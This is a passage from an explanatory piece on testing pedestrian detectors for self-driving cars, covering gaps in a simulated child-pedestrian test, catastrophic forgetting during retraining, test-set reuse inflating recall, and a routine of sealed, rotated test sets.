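Luo and colleagues split the street scenes by source recording, so no recording supplies both training and test streets. They do not describe a similar split for the pedestrians. Their library contains 2,545 adult models and eight child models. Over five rounds, training uses 1,680 events with adults and 420 with children, and the final test uses 160 and 40, respectively. If the software draws pedestrians at random from the whole library for both training and testing, about half of the test adults would already have appeared in training, and each child model would have appeared about 50 times. For children, the test would then measure detection of familiar models on new streets.

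Splitting the child models would not solve the problem, because eight are too few. There are two at each of four heights from 1.10 to 1.40 metres, and five of the eight come from the same modelling program. Even if the team held out four and a driving model handled them all perfectly, it could still fail on up to 53% of children by the zero-failure formula, assuming the four were a random draw.

The published results do not separate children from adults. If every event carries equal weight, ReCogDrive's 76.5% could combine 85% on adults with 42.5% on children. The study therefore supports conclusions about these simulated pedestrians as a group, but not about children specifically. The track test adds only one child-sized dummy.

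The cycle also could not have corrected a weakness with children by itself, because it groups failures only by warning time and keeps the share of child events at 20% however the model performs on them. An automatic check also discards a training event if an ordinary detector does not recognise the pedestrian as a person. This removes faulty renderings, but it can remove the people whom a recall test is meant to find. A team using such a cycle to improve recall should group failures by appearance type and have someone look at the discarded images.

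### Forgetting the pedestrians it used to find

Retraining can also lower recall on people the detector used to find. Fine-tuning, which continues training from the existing weights on new data, changes weights the detector needs for the old data. This is called catastrophic forgetting, although the loss is often partial.

Molahasani, Etemad and Greenspan (2023), in *Continual Learning for Out-of-Distribution Pedestrian Detection*, measured it for Faster R-CNN, the general detector used in several of the earlier comparisons. They trained it on either CrowdHuman or CityPersons, then fine-tuned it on the other. To limit the forgetting, they adapted a method called elastic weight consolidation:

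1. Train the detector on the first dataset and save its weights.
2. Estimate how important each weight is by calculating how strongly the detector's error on the first dataset responds to a small change in it.
3. Fine-tune on the second dataset with an added penalty for moving weights away from their saved values.

The penalty is the sum over all weights of (λ/2) × F × (θ − θ_old)², where θ is the current weight, θ_old is the saved one, F is the weight's importance and λ is a setting that balances new learning against remembering. The penalty keeps important weights near their old values and lets unimportant ones change freely. The original method calculates importance from the network's output. A detector outputs both class scores and box coordinates, on very different scales, so the team calculated importance from the training error instead, which already combines the two.

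The log-average miss rates, in percent, were:

| First dataset, then second | Tested on | Before fine-tuning | Plain fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdHuman, then CityPersons | CrowdHuman (old) | 55.5 | 63.2 | 58.5 |
| CrowdHuman, then CityPersons | CityPersons (new) | 32.7 | 25.3 | 23.7 |
| CityPersons, then CrowdHuman | CityPersons (old) | 23.4 | 36.0 | 31.4 |
| CityPersons, then CrowdHuman | CrowdHuman (new) | 64.2 | 59.0 | 56.0 |

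Plain fine-tuning raised the miss rate on the old data by 8 and 13 points. The penalty reduced these increases to 3 and 8 points, and the detector also did slightly better on the new data. The team chose λ by trying several values and doesn't mention using separate data to do so, so the reported results may be slightly better than the method would achieve on fresh data.

Later methods reduce forgetting. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Knowledge Refreshing for Domain-Incremental Object Detection*, trained a newer detector on BDD100K, then Cityscapes, then a rainy version of Cityscapes. Their method freezes the old weights, adds a small set of new ones for each dataset, and steers training away from directions that would disturb what the detector learned before. After training on all three datasets, mAP across them was 58.2, compared with 43.6 for plain fine-tuning. These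 figures cover all road objects, so the benefit for pedestrians may differ.

A carmaker that still has its old training images can take the simpler option of mixing them with the new ones, which is called replay. In *TiROD* (2024), a benchmark for small robots, replay consistently did better than methods that only restrict changes to the weights. Luo and colleagues found that four rounds of their cycle raised ReCogDrive's error on ordinary driving by 41% when they used none of the original driving data. When half of the training data came from the original task, the error rose by only 4%, but the collision-free rate was 76.7%, compared with 79.6% without replay.

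How developers label the people added to the training data may also affect how much the detector forgets. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports less forgetting when familiar classes change in appearance than when new classes are added. This is a reason to label wheelchair users as pedestrians rather than give them their own class, unless the car needs the distinction.

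Average recall can hide forgetting, because gains on some people cancel out losses on others. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, updated driving planners in seven steps and compared each result with the version in service. After updates with replay, one planner passed 5 of 56 scenarios that the original had failed, but failed 9 that it had passed. A tester can likewise count the pedestrians that a retrained detector newly finds and those it newly misses. The tester should compare each version with the detector now in the cars, because several small losses in a row can go unnoticed if each version is compared only with the one before.

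### How a test set wears out

Using the same held-out set to choose between versions of a detector can inflate the reported recall, even if none of the set's images enter training. Suppose ten versions each have a true recall of 90%, and the tester runs all of them on the same 50 people. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will by chance find 48 people on average, or 96%. If the tester chooses that version, its reported recall will be six points higher than its recall on the road. In practice the versions miss many of the same people, so the inflation is smaller.

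Repeated feedback makes this worse, because developers keep the changes that happened to suit those 50 people. Feng, Pennello and colleagues simulated a developer who tries to exploit a test set of 100 cases in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022). The developer started with the best possible model and proposed 50 changes, all harmful. Testing each change separately at a 10% error level approved at least one in 75% of simulations.

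Ordinary tuning does much less damage. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models for classifying images and text and chose the training settings using either validation data or the test data itself. Choosing on the test data inflated the scores, but in 20 of the 24 main comparisons the inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs, and the ranking of the models barely changed. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) likewise describes newly collected versions of two famous image benchmarks, which revealed little or no such inflation in scores on the originals after years of use. It suggests that different models make similar errors, which leaves less room to pick a model that scores well by chance.

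These results only partly apply to a recall test on rare pedestrians. Fregonara and colleagues had thousands of examples in each dataset, while a tester may have 40 wheelchair users. Their procedure also used only the score, whereas developers who study each missed person and collect similar images learn far more about the test set.

### A routine for repeated tests

Developers need to inspect misses to fix them, while the release decision needs people whom nobody has inspected. The tester can meet both needs by keeping separate sets:

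1. **Divide each type on arrival.** Some people go to training, some to a development set that anyone may inspect, and the rest to two or more sealed sets.
2. **Limit the looks.** Open a sealed set only for a release decision, fix the number of decisions in advance, and tell the developers only whether the detector passed.
3. **Retest every old type after each update.** Compare the new detector with the one in the cars, and list the people in the development set whom only the old one finds.
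4. **Rotate the sets.** When the looks run out or someone has inspected the misses, move the sealed set to development and open the next one. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends the same for a series of benchmark rounds.
5. **Add types from road incidents.** Collect new people of the type for both training and testing.

Each additional test raises the number of people needed. By the zero-failure formula, 99 people detected without a miss support a miss rate below 3%, but only in a single test. With up to five attempts, the tester can divide the 5% error probability by five, which raises the number of people to 152. That is enough only if testing stops at the first pass. If the developers keep submitting updates after a pass, the five pass-or-fail results could lead them to any of 31 different versions. Dividing the 5% by 31 raises the number to 212. Feng and colleagues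 describe more efficient ways to divide the error probability, such as reusing the part assigned to a version that passed.

Old test sets remain useful after they are rotated into training, because a fall in recall on people the detector has already trained on is a clear sign of forgetting. Luo and colleagues saw a similar fall when they taught ReCogDrive to stop at stop signs. Its collision-free rate with pedestrians dropped from 76.5% to 66.9% after two rounds, then recovered to 73.3% after four, so a single test at the end would have missed most of the drop.

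After a crash like the one in Tempe, developers could reconstruct the scene, train on it and confirm that the retrained detector finds the victim and her bicycle. To learn whether it finds people pushing bicycles in general, the tester needs to try it on many others, with different bicycles, bags and clothes, on other roads.
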